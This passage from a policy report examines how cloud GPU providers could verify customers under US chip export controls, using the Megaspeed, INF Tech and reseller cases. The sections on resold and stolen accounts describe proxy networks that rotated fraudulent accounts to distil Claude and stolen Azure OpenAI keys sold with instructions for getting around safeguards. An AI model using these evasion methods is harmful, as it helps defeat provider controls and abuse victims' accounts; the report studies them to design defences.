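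| A company register changes | From days to more than a year, depending on the country and the stake | Fair for shareholders of record, poor for people behind them | Perhaps, if the provider watches Kestrel as well as Ostrand |
| A commercial ownership database changes | Usually some time after the filing or report it relies on | Wider coverage than one register, but with gaps and inherited errors | If the vendor covers Kestrel and recognises B |
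| The press reports a merger | Often before the sale closes | Good for large deals and listed companies, poor for small private ones | Probably not |
| The government updates a restricted-party list | The same day, if the provider screens daily | Very good for named parties, but it does not show share sales | No |

The last trigger is still useful because if B had bought its 55 percent before BIS listed B, Ostrand would have become restricted on the day of the listing. To notice the change, the provider would have to compare the new list with every name in Ostrand's ownership chain. A search for "Ostrand Robotics" would find nothing, because under the affiliates rule the government's combined screening list no longer names every restricted company. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that BIS therefore tells exporters to screen the list and check ownership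 separately.

Suppliers mostly use commercial databases to check ownership, and BIS points exporters to them. But Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, warns that no tool has complete ownership data. It asks whether BIS would punish a company that relied on a good tool and missed an owner. BIS could do so under strict liability, and if it did so often, paying for better data would give suppliers little protection.

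Ostrand's provider would need a contract term that covers every level of ownership, not only sales of Ostrand's own shares, and that requires Ostrand to obtain the same promise from its large shareholders. The provider could limit its database searches to the few customers that already have a listed minority owner.

### What company registers can and cannot show

The UK has one of the more open registers, but even its published information is poorly suited to a 50 percent test. Companies must report a new controller within weeks, but the register records controllers' shareholdings in bands, and the lowest band runs from just over 25 percent to exactly 50 percent. An owner that goes from 49 to 50 percent therefore reaches the US threshold without changing band. Two listed owners with 25 percent each would also reach the threshold together, but neither would have to appear as a controller on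 the basis of its shares. Private companies also file details of their shareholders, but may update them as rarely as once a year.

For years nobody verified most of what British companies filed. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 registered controllers under the age of two, and five people who together controlled more than 6,000 companies. The UK began to require identity checks for directors and controllers in November 2025. These checks should remove many invented people, but a nominee, a real person who holds shares for somebody else, can still pass them. Outside the UK, the public may see less ownership information, in the EU partly for privacy reasons.

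The best-known evidence on how easy it is to obtain an anonymous company comes from *Global Shell Games* (2014), a field experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that form companies, in more than 180 countries. They randomly varied the emails, so that some came from apparently low-risk customers, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing, offered extra money, or mentioned the international rules on identifying customers.

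In 48 percent of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not, on average, make firms more likely to follow them. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made firms less likely to ask for certified documents.

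The experiment shows that, at the time, a buyer willing to send a few more emails could probably find a firm that would form a company without knowing who was behind it. A register that relied on that firm's information would be wrong from the start. But the experiment is more than a decade old, and several countries have since tightened their laws. It also tested what firms asked for by email when someone wanted a new company, so it does not measure how many register entries are false or how often existing companies report a sale.

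The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have given the United States a national ownership register by making roughly 32 million companies report their owners to FinCEN, and any changes within 30 days. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but can leave out American owners.

The exemption affects investigators more than cloud providers, because the database was for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks. The affiliates rule does not restrict US companies, but a foreign customer may be owned through one, and a company in a state such as Delaware does not have to publish its shareholders.

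### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its own ownership test in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries could reach its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. In its notice *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, it barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a country, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models to help develop their own.

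Anthropic sells the use of models rather than chips, but a cloud provider could put the same test in its terms. The test doesn't depend on a government list, so Tarnbrook, the X-ray company whose founders sold 90 percent of it to a Chinese-owned group, would fail on the day of the sale. Under the affiliates rule, the sale would matter only if the new owners were listed or themselves restricted. In this respect, Anthropic's policy is closer to the data-centre rule.

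A stake of exactly 50 percent meets both American tests but not Anthropic's numerical one, although Anthropic's broader language about control might cover it. The notice doesn't specify how to count ownership through a chain of companies. If A and B were both Chinese, Ostrand would meet the ownership threshold by OFAC's method but fall below it by simple multiplication. The notice also doesn't specify how often Anthropic will re-check its customers' owners.

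An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's ownership test would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A competitor without such a test could take the customers Anthropic turns away, which is one argument for putting the test into law. But a company can change its own terms in a day, and Anthropic's test stayed in force when the affiliates rule became part of a trade negotiation.

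### Control without shares, and errors in the data

A company can control another without owning half of it. It may appoint most of the other's directors, hold a loan that the other cannot repay, or be its only customer. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* reports that BIS chose to test ownership because control is difficult to test in practice. The choice is defensible because two analysts with the same share register should reach the same percentage but could easily disagree about who controls the company. Another export rule covers companies that act as a front for a listed one, regardless of shareholdings, but only if the supplier knows or has reason to know that they do.

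Owners can also avoid the rule by keeping their stake just below 50 percent. If B had bought 49 percent of Kestrel instead of 55, none of Kestrel's shares in Ostrand would have counted, and B might have had nearly the same influence. BIS asked for comments on a lower threshold. A 25 percent threshold would cover more of these arrangements, but owners could then keep their stakes at 24 percent, and providers would have to investigate many more ordinary minority investors. Kharon describes a simpler method, in which owners transfer their shares to relatives or close associates while the companies continue to share addresses and functions. The listed owner's stake falls to zero on paper, so a provider would have a better chance of detecting the connection from the shared address than from ownership records.

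Bad data can also make an innocent company look restricted. A database may confuse two companies with similar names, or still show a listed shareholder that sold its stake last year. USCBC (2025), a trade group for American companies that do business with China, asked BIS to restrict only affiliates it has named, instead of using open-ended ownership tracing. Named listings would be easier to check, and companies would know that they are restricted, but the delay that let listed companies set up replacements would return. BIS could reduce the problem by publishing the larger affiliates it knows about while keeping the general rule, and it has said that it may give such guidance.

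BIS expected its rule to lead to only 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. Those figures leave out the searches suppliers would run on customers who turn out to have no listed owners, and the customers whom nervous suppliers would drop without applying for a licence. A company can ask BIS for an exclusion from the affiliates rule, but it can't ask BIS to review a cloud provider's decision to close its account over a database error, because BIS didn't make that decision. Unless the law requires the provider to stop service immediately, it could show the customer the ownership record and set a short deadline for correcting any errors, refusing access to additional chips in the meantime.

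## Megaspeed, INF Tech and compute leased through intermediaries

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, changed owners twice in 2023 and then became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, rented Nvidia chips in Indonesia that it could not have freely bought for use in China. In both cases, several companies stood between the chip maker and the user, and each had reason to check mainly its direct customer.

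### How Megaspeed changed hands

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming group 7Road, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In March 2023, five months after the first US chip restrictions, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by the businesswoman Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, her company sold it to Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed the month before. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

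Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reports from company filings that Megaspeed's assets rose almost ninety-fold in 2024, to nearly $3 billion, and that its liabilities rose to nearly the same figure. Lenders, suppliers or customers paying in advance must therefore have funded almost all of the growth.

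From November 2023, suppliers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. They could ship to Megaspeed without one if its owner, Swiftdata, had no Chinese parent, as appeared to be the case.

### What is known, alleged and denied

Singapore's company register shows that Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed's shares. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners ran it entirely outside China. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, reports a network of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China, which is much weaker than a finding that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed.

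The register did not reliably show who ran the company. It lists Huang as managing director only from March to November 2023, but the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) calls her the chief executive at the time of an inspection in June 2025. The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says* (2026) reports that, according to Megaspeed, she left on 30 August 2025. A provider that relied on the register would have recorded her departure 21 months too early.

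The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports did not match its data centres, but found no clear evidence of illegal transfers. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* repeats a New York Times report that US inspectors visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 and found servers still in shipping crates. Nvidia said it had inspected the data centres several times and accounted for all the chips. Megaspeed denies breaking export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according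 to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Swiftdata, to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had emerged by then. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Singapore's prime minister said the country was still investigating whether the company had broken Singapore law.

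The Chinese technology group Alibaba may have used the chips that stayed in South-East Asia. Bloomberg named it as a client, and *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, calls it the primary customer. If they are right, the rental was probably lawful at the time. BIS also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

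### Who could have checked Megaspeed again

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, and export controls rely heavily on what buyers declare at the point of sale, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. Megaspeed's servers came from Aivres, a Californian company linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US had already placed restrictions on Inspur, but these did not cover its American affiliate.

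Each company in the chain held a different part of the evidence. Little about their actual files is public, so the table shows what each company could have known.

| Company | Whose file it would hold | What it could see | Event that could have prompted a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Megaspeed, as a cloud partner | Its history, owners and accounts | The sale to Swiftdata, then orders far beyond its cash |
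| Aivres, the server seller | Megaspeed | The size and destination of each order | A sudden rise in orders |
| Bridge Data Centres, a landlord in Malaysia | Megaspeed, as a tenant | Deliveries and power use | Servers delivered but not switched on |
| Megaspeed, the cloud operator | Its own customers, reportedly including Alibaba | Who rented the chips, and how many | A new parent company, a larger order or subletting |

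Nvidia had the best opportunity to scrutinise Megaspeed. In a letter that restates the New York Times report, US senator Cotton (2025) put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in a year, so the account was easily large enough to justify an analyst's time. A former official told The New York Times (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*) that Megaspeed's ownership claims were among the warning signs that should have made Nvidia question the relationship.

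A supplier could also have compared the number of chips with the power reserved to run them. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 136,000 of them need about 200 megawatts. Megaspeed had reserved more than 60 megawatts at Bridge's Malaysian campus. Its other sites could account for the gap, but the supplier could have asked to see the leases for them.

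A check of shareholders would have missed some warning signs. To secure its contractual obligations, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment in June 2024 to Apex, a company owned by Alibaba, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). This gave Apex a possible claim on the equipment, though no shares had changed hands. The pledge appears in Malaysian corporate records, so a supplier could have found it by searching for secured debts as well as owners. Culper Research, which was betting that Nvidia's share price would fall, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's purchases through Apex.

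In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit that an interior design firm says it has occupied for over four years. A visit alone would have raised questions, but Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by then.

An inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot tell from the count who logs in to them. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that its visits to data centres used by Speedmatrix were routine monitoring and did not clear the company (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

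### INF Tech's chips in Indonesia

INF Tech's case is simpler because nobody seems to have hidden who the user was. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres had sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers, containing about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat had arranged for INF Tech to be the customer. The servers went into a Jakarta data centre, and INF Tech planned to use them for work on finance and scientific research. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls.

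| Link | Who held the file | What that company knew | Event that could have prompted a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Aivres | Nvidia | That Aivres sold servers on to others | A large resale abroad |
| Aivres to Indosat | Aivres | That the buyer was an established telecoms company | Indosat signing a Chinese tenant for the racks |
| Indosat to INF Tech | Indosat | That the user was a Chinese company, and its stated purpose | A military client, a new owner or a change of purpose |
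| INF Tech to any users of its own | INF Tech | Who used its models or spare chips | A new outside user |

Based on the reported facts, each step appears to have been lawful at the time. Indonesia was not under the same chip restrictions as China, Indosat was not a Chinese company, and nothing reported about INF Tech's work brought the rental under BIS's May 2025 guidance. The same 32 racks total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit that the November 2026 rule sets for a customer with a Chinese parent.

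In this case, Aivres could have re-checked Indosat every month and found nothing wrong, because Indosat's owners were well known, its business was real and the chips were where it said they were. The only customer records that mattered were the ones Indosat held on INF Tech. But with Megaspeed, closer checks on the direct customer would probably have revealed a good deal.

A similar arrangement appeared in March 2026. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for the South-East Asian firm Aolani Cloud to buy 36,000 Blackwell chips from Aivres for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, which is 4 percent of the $2.5 billion planned.

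### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites a figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents for the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one. The total TPP is about 10.6 billion, nearly 900 times the limit in the November rule.

Readers cannot easily tell from the figure alone which data centres it includes. Customs records count chips crossing a border but do not show who rents them afterwards. Anyone making such an estimate has to identify the data centres that serve Chinese companies, work out how many chips they contain and decide what share Chinese customers use. The last step is usually the least reliable because rental contracts are private.

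The reported cases offer a rough check on the total. By TPP, each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

| Case | Reported chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | 136,000, more than half of them Blackwell | 240,000, if half are Blackwell and the rest match an H100 |
| ByteDance through Aolani | 36,000 Blackwell, mostly still planned in March 2026 | 91,000 |
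| INF Tech through Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwell | 5,800 |

Together these come to roughly half of 670,000, which makes the larger figure plausible as an order of magnitude but doesn't confirm it. Megaspeed may have rented many of its chips to customers outside China, or may no longer have all of them if the allegations are true. Aolani may not have received most of its order. On the other hand, the table includes only three arrangements that journalists happened to uncover.

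### Passing the checks down the chain

If a provider checks only its direct customer, a restricted user can rent from that customer instead. C4ADS wants suppliers to verify end users after the sale and to treat compliance as a continuing obligation. Private companies in a supply chain usually do this with a flow-down clause, a contract term that requires the customer to impose the same duties on its own customers. The KYC condition in BIS's January 2026 licensing rule is close to a flow-down clause.

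For cloud compute, the clause could require a reseller to:

- identify each customer and its ultimate parent before giving it access
- repeat those checks on the same schedule, and after the same events, as the provider does
- report a new parent company, or a large increase in chips, within a set number of days
- put the same terms in its contract with any customer that also resells
- keep records that the provider or an independent auditor can inspect
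- suspend a customer that fails a check, with the provider free to cut off the chips if it does not

The reporting deadline matters more as the chain of resellers gets longer. Suppose a provider rents to one reseller, which rents to a second, which rents to the user. Each company checks its own customer once a year and reports changes only when asked. If the user's parent company changes just after a check, the provider might not learn of it for almost three years. If each reseller must report a change within ten days of learning of it, the longest delay falls to about a year and 20 days.

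Reports also need to include customer names and quantities. If three resellers each sublet 500 H100s in one data centre to the same Chinese-owned company, each supplies about 7.9 million TPP and could truthfully report that no customer is above the limit. With names and quantities, the provider could add the three leases together and find that the company has 23.7 million.

Resellers have good commercial reasons to resist this, since their customer list may be their main asset and the provider could use it to approach the customers directly. An independent auditor could hold the names and tell the provider only when a total crosses the limit. But somebody would have to pay the auditor, and every reseller would have to use the same one or share data with the others.

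The clause is also hard to enforce beyond the provider's direct customer. In many legal systems, a provider can generally sue only the company it signed a contract with, so it may have no claim against that company's own customers. A front company will agree to the clause even if it plans to break it. Resellers have a reason not to report a restricted customer, because they would lose the income from that customer and may never be audited if they stay quiet.

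After a breach, a cloud provider can cut off the customer's access to the chips, but a company that has sold the chips can only refuse future orders and support, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. A landlord can end the lease, but Megaspeed's landlord, Bridge, did not tell its lenders that Megaspeed was leaving until February 2026, and it gave no reason. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about eight months earlier.

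A cloud provider could rely less on its resellers by requiring a direct contract with anyone who uses more than, say, 500 H100s, even if a reseller arranges the deal and sends the bills. The provider would then hold the files on large users itself and leave those on small users to the reseller. A user could still split its order among several resellers under false names, but it would have to maintain each false identity for as long as it needed the chips.

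## Resold, shared and stolen cloud accounts

The Megaspeed and INF Tech cases involved companies that bought servers or signed leases. A restricted user can also get computing power through someone else's ordinary customer account, when the account holder sells or lends access or a thief takes over the account.

### What the account holder knows

Tarnbrook's cloud account could be resold, shared or stolen. The company might sell another firm access to its spare chips. As a favour, one of the founders might give a login to a research group at the university that owns 10 percent of the company. Or an engineer might publish some code and forget that it contains an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. Anyone who finds the key can use the account.

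| Situation | What the holder knows | What happens if the provider repeats the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Holder sells access | That strangers are using the account, and that admitting it would end the income | The holder passes |
| Holder lends access | Who is using the account, but perhaps not that the terms forbid it | The holder passes |
| Thief takes over | Often nothing until a warning or a large bill arrives | The holder passes if the provider reaches the holder, and the thief probably fails if the provider reaches the thief |

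Repeating the signup check therefore does little on its own. Tarnbrook's founder could send a new photo of her passport every month while a thief kept running programs under her company's name. Asking a different question, for example who else uses the account, would probably get an honest answer from someone who lends their account but not from someone who sells it.

Providers' terms may treat selling and lending alike. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen accounts, quotes a customer agreement that generally forbids customers to rent, lease or lend Microsoft's products, or to use them to host services for others. The agreement also makes the customer responsible for its "end users". Tarnbrook's employees are clearly end users, but it is less clear whether the university's researchers are.

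### The accounts that resold Claude

Anthropic has described in detail a case of resold access to AI models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says they wanted to train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

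Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so the AI companies used proxy services, which send their customers' requests through many accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a single busy programmer might produce. Anthropic found the pattern mainly by comparing accounts with each other and with outside information:

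- DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in step, in identical patterns, and shared payment methods.
- Internet addresses and other technical details linked accounts together, and some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
- Other companies had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their own services.

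This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors. The three companies had not responded to requests for comment when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic doesn't explain how the accounts got through signup, so outsiders can't tell how many had a real person behind them who would have passed a second check. It does say that the fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has strengthened verification for those programmes.

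The stronger checks did not end the trade. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic described a later campaign, from 22 April to 5 June, by operators it linked to Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* and Lawfare both report about 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, or roughly 26 per account per day. The campaign might have been larger without the new checks, but the operators could evidently still get accounts in bulk.

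Resellers don't seem to feel they need to hide. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reports that they advertise on public sites, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of one Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

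### What carries over to GPU rental

Anthropic receives every prompt, so it can notice thousands of accounts asking nearly the same question. A GPU provider usually can't see its customers' work, so it would have to rely on payment cards, login addresses and timing, which also helped in the Claude case.

Work is harder to split across GPU accounts. A proxy service can spread millions of requests over thousands of accounts because each request is independent, but a reseller could not assemble a good training cluster from many separate accounts. The reseller could more easily serve someone who only wants to run finished models. Ninety-five accounts with one eight-GPU server each would have 760 H100s between them, slightly more than the November rule lets a Chinese-owned company rent in one data centre without a licence.

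A reseller whose account is closed can open another. To recognise the new account, the provider has to keep the old one's payment details and login addresses long enough to compare them. BSA's 2024 proposal to cap record-keeping at 90 days after an account closes would let a reseller who waits that long return without being recognised.

Cooperation between companies probably matters for both kinds of service. The proxy networks spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so each company may have seen only part of the network. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. This partly substitutes for a shared fraud database like the one British banks have.

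### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

Microsoft says it discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images on its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. It concluded that a group it calls Storm-2139 had stolen the keys. Microsoft made these allegations in a civil case it filed against ten unidentified people in December 2024, and it named four of them the following February.

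Microsoft's complaint alleges systematic theft from several customers, some of them American companies, but says the precise method is unknown. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says that members of the group collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources. The group then resold access, often at several levels of service and price, with instructions for getting around the safeguards. The buyers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

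A stolen account can therefore supply a resale business, and the person using it may be two steps away from the verified customer. The victims had presumably passed whatever checks Microsoft made when they signed up, and would have passed them again.

Microsoft noticed the thefts because of the content the users made. The stolen keys were valid, and most Azure services require only a valid key by default. Three of the unnamed defendants apparently used stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a search for prohibited images would not have identified them. A GPU provider doesn't normally see its customers' output, so it could not detect any thief this way.

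A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft reports that the seizure disrupted the operation and led some members to blame one another. Microsoft gives no figures for thefts before and after the seizure, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Ten minutes to start, three weeks to stop

*GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a case closer to GPU rental. Starting on 2 November 2025, someone used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on AWS customers' accounts. The credentials gave near-administrator access. The intruder checked how many machines each account could run and had miners working within ten minutes of getting in. Some of the machine types the intruder tried to use had GPUs or other AI chips.

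AWS detected the stolen credentials because the intruder connected from an unusual network and location and ran commands that were unusual for those accounts. Its engineers first identified the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, much as Anthropic had found its resellers. AWS's monitoring could also recognise connections to known mining sites. A thief training a model would not need to contact such sites, and might look much like any other customer with a new project.

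AWS calls its own detection tools highly effective, but it doesn't report how many accounts the intruder used, how long the mining lasted or how many honest customers set off the same alerts.

Thieves can use a stolen key for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the keys were stolen from suppliers, the company could have lost them even if its own systems were secure. Victims may also have to pay for what the thief uses. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), on the use of stolen cloud accounts to run AI models, reports fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands and an underground market for the credentials. A customer billed monthly may not learn of the theft until the bill arrives.

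### Asking the user to log in again

Re-authentication means asking someone who is already logged in to prove their identity again before a sensitive action, such as creating an API key, changing a recovery phone number or requesting more GPUs. The proof is often a second factor, such as a prompt the user approves on a phone. Providers can do this in seconds, whereas checking passports and company records again might take days.

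Re-authentication works best against a thief who has only a password. A program that uses an API key has no person present to approve a prompt, so the provider would have to require a human login every time for certain actions. It also does not stop a willing seller, who can approve the prompt whenever a buyer needs it.

AWS recommends a second factor for every user and credentials that expire quickly, but does not say how many thefts either prevents. Google's figures on how intruders get into its cloud customers' systems give a rough idea of how much stronger logins could achieve. *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributes 47.1 percent of incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or absent credentials. The *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* on the second half describes a shift towards flaws in software that customers run themselves, which TechRadar puts at 44.5 percent of initial break-ins. Stronger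 logins may not stop an intruder who enters through such a flaw. The figures cover all kinds of attack, so the shares for stolen GPU time could be quite different.

A thief can also persuade the real holder to approve the prompt. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a group, Storm-2949, that took over cloud accounts by abusing the password reset process. The attackers reportedly posed as IT support and told victims they urgently needed to verify their accounts. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Warns Storm-2949 Is Stealing Data From Microsoft 365 And Azure*, once a victim approved the prompt, the attacker changed the password, removed the victim's second factor and registered a device of their own. After that, only the attacker could pass further prompts.

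Providers could make this harder by treating a new device as untrusted for a few days. During that time the user could continue existing work but could not create keys or order more chips, and the provider would send a warning to the contact details it held before the change.

### Tying a session to a device

After a user logs in, a service usually gives their browser or program a token, a piece of data that proves the login took place. Anyone who copies the token can often continue the session without a password or second factor. Anthropic reports that one criminal group stole more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's business login system, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

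Device binding makes a copied token useless on other computers. The user's computer creates a secret key and keeps it in protected hardware, and the service accepts the token only if the computer can show that it holds the key. For programs that run on servers, a provider can get some of the same protection by accepting an API key only from networks the customer has listed.

Device binding should stop a thief who has copied a token to another machine. It would not have stopped Storm-2949 from registering a new device, and it doesn't help if the thief controls the account holder's computer. Sellers can work around it by routing customers' requests through the approved machine, much as proxy services already route requests through their accounts. The AWS and Microsoft reports don't measure how much device binding reduces account theft, so the argument for it is based on how it works.

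### Limiting what an account can order

A quota is the largest number of machines of a given type that an account may run. It limits the damage even if every identity check fails. In the AWS case, the intruder set up groups of machines that could each grow to 999, but ran into the accounts' quotas and then began using what remained of them.

The same case shows why a generous quota is a risk to its owner. Suppose Tarnbrook has permission to run 4,096 GPUs but normally runs 1,000. A thief could start another 3,096 without asking anyone. If the provider lowered unused quota after a month or two, the thief would have to request an increase, and the provider could then ask a founder to log in again and confirm the order by phone. However, Tarnbrook would also face a delay whenever it suddenly needed more chips.

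Limiting what each login can do can help in a similar way. Storm-2949 tried to add its own credentials to an application's account so that it could get back in without the stolen user accounts. According to Microsoft, the attempt failed because the compromised user lacked the necessary permissions. This is a single incident, but it is one of the few published examples of a control that demonstrably blocked an intruder's next step.

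### Checking that the user is the verified holder

A provider could compare the person using an account with the person it verified at signup, for example by asking for a live video and matching it to the passport photo. This might work for an account that belongs to one individual. A thief would probably fail, and so would a borrower if the provider asked at an unexpected time. But a seller could keep the verified person available to take the test.

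The comparison makes less sense for a company. Tarnbrook's provider verified two founders, but the engineers who log in each day have never shown it their passports. A more useful check would give each engineer a separate login, ask Tarnbrook to confirm the list of names every few months, and look into any login that several people seem to share. To keep renting its spare chips to an outside firm, Tarnbrook would then have to list that firm's staff under invented job titles, and someone at Tarnbrook would have to sign a false statement. This would stop some casual lending, though not a determined seller, and it would give the provider clear grounds to close the account if it found out.

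### When an honest customer looks like a thief

Most of the warning signs also fit honest customers. A university laboratory may have one account that twenty people on three continents use at all hours. A contractor logs in from another company's network, often in another country. An engineer at a conference connects from a city where nobody at the firm has worked, the kind of unusual location that alerted AWS.

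Because thefts are rare, even an accurate test would mostly flag honest people. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts and thieves control ten of them. A test that catches 90 percent of stolen accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones would flag nine stolen accounts and about 100 honest ones, so only about one flagged account in twelve would be stolen. A real search, Nationwide's for business use, did only slightly better and confirmed about one case for every eight customers it flagged.

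A provider that suspended accounts because of logins from China would mainly catch travellers, since a careful reseller would make its traffic appear to come from somewhere else. For example, a Chinese doctoral student at a British laboratory may log in from her parents' home in China during the holidays. The November rule depends on where companies have their headquarters, so her trip does not make the laboratory a covered customer, though the provider's own terms might forbid use from China.

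The harm from a mistake depends on how the provider responds to the alert. A request to log in again takes the student a minute. A suspension could stop a training run that has been going for weeks, lose her unsaved work and make her miss a deadline. It therefore makes sense to start with the login request, and to block only new machines and new keys while the provider asks questions. If the evidence of theft is strong, the provider may have to act at once, and the real account holder would usually want it to.

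### How an appeal could work

Microsoft's complaint describes how the company handles suspected misuse of its AI service, and providers could adapt this procedure. Software flags an account, and an employee may review the flagged material and confirm or correct the finding. If the employee confirms it, Microsoft emails the customer. Except in severe or repeated cases, Microsoft usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem before suspending or ending the customer's access. The procedure deals with harmful content, and the complaint does not mention an appeal to anyone outside the team that made the decision.

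When a customer's identity is disputed, the provider should use a phone number or second contact that has been on file for some time as well as email, because a thief may control the inbox. The notice should name the kind of evidence involved, such as logins from two countries within an hour, and give a deadline for a reply. A laboratory could reply with a list of its members, a company could send its contract with a contractor, and a travelling engineer could confirm her trip through her employer. An employee who had no part in the original decision should then review the reply.

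Resellers would also learn from the notices which habits to change. A provider can reduce this problem by giving the general reason and keeping its exact thresholds private, but honest customers would then find it harder to show that the system had made a mistake.

A customer that loses its appeal should normally still be able to retrieve its data, unless the law forbids it. If the customer wins, the provider should restore the account's quota and correct any warning it has sent to other companies. Otherwise, another provider could refuse to rent chips to a customer that has already cleared its name.

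## Reviews triggered by a customer's GPU use

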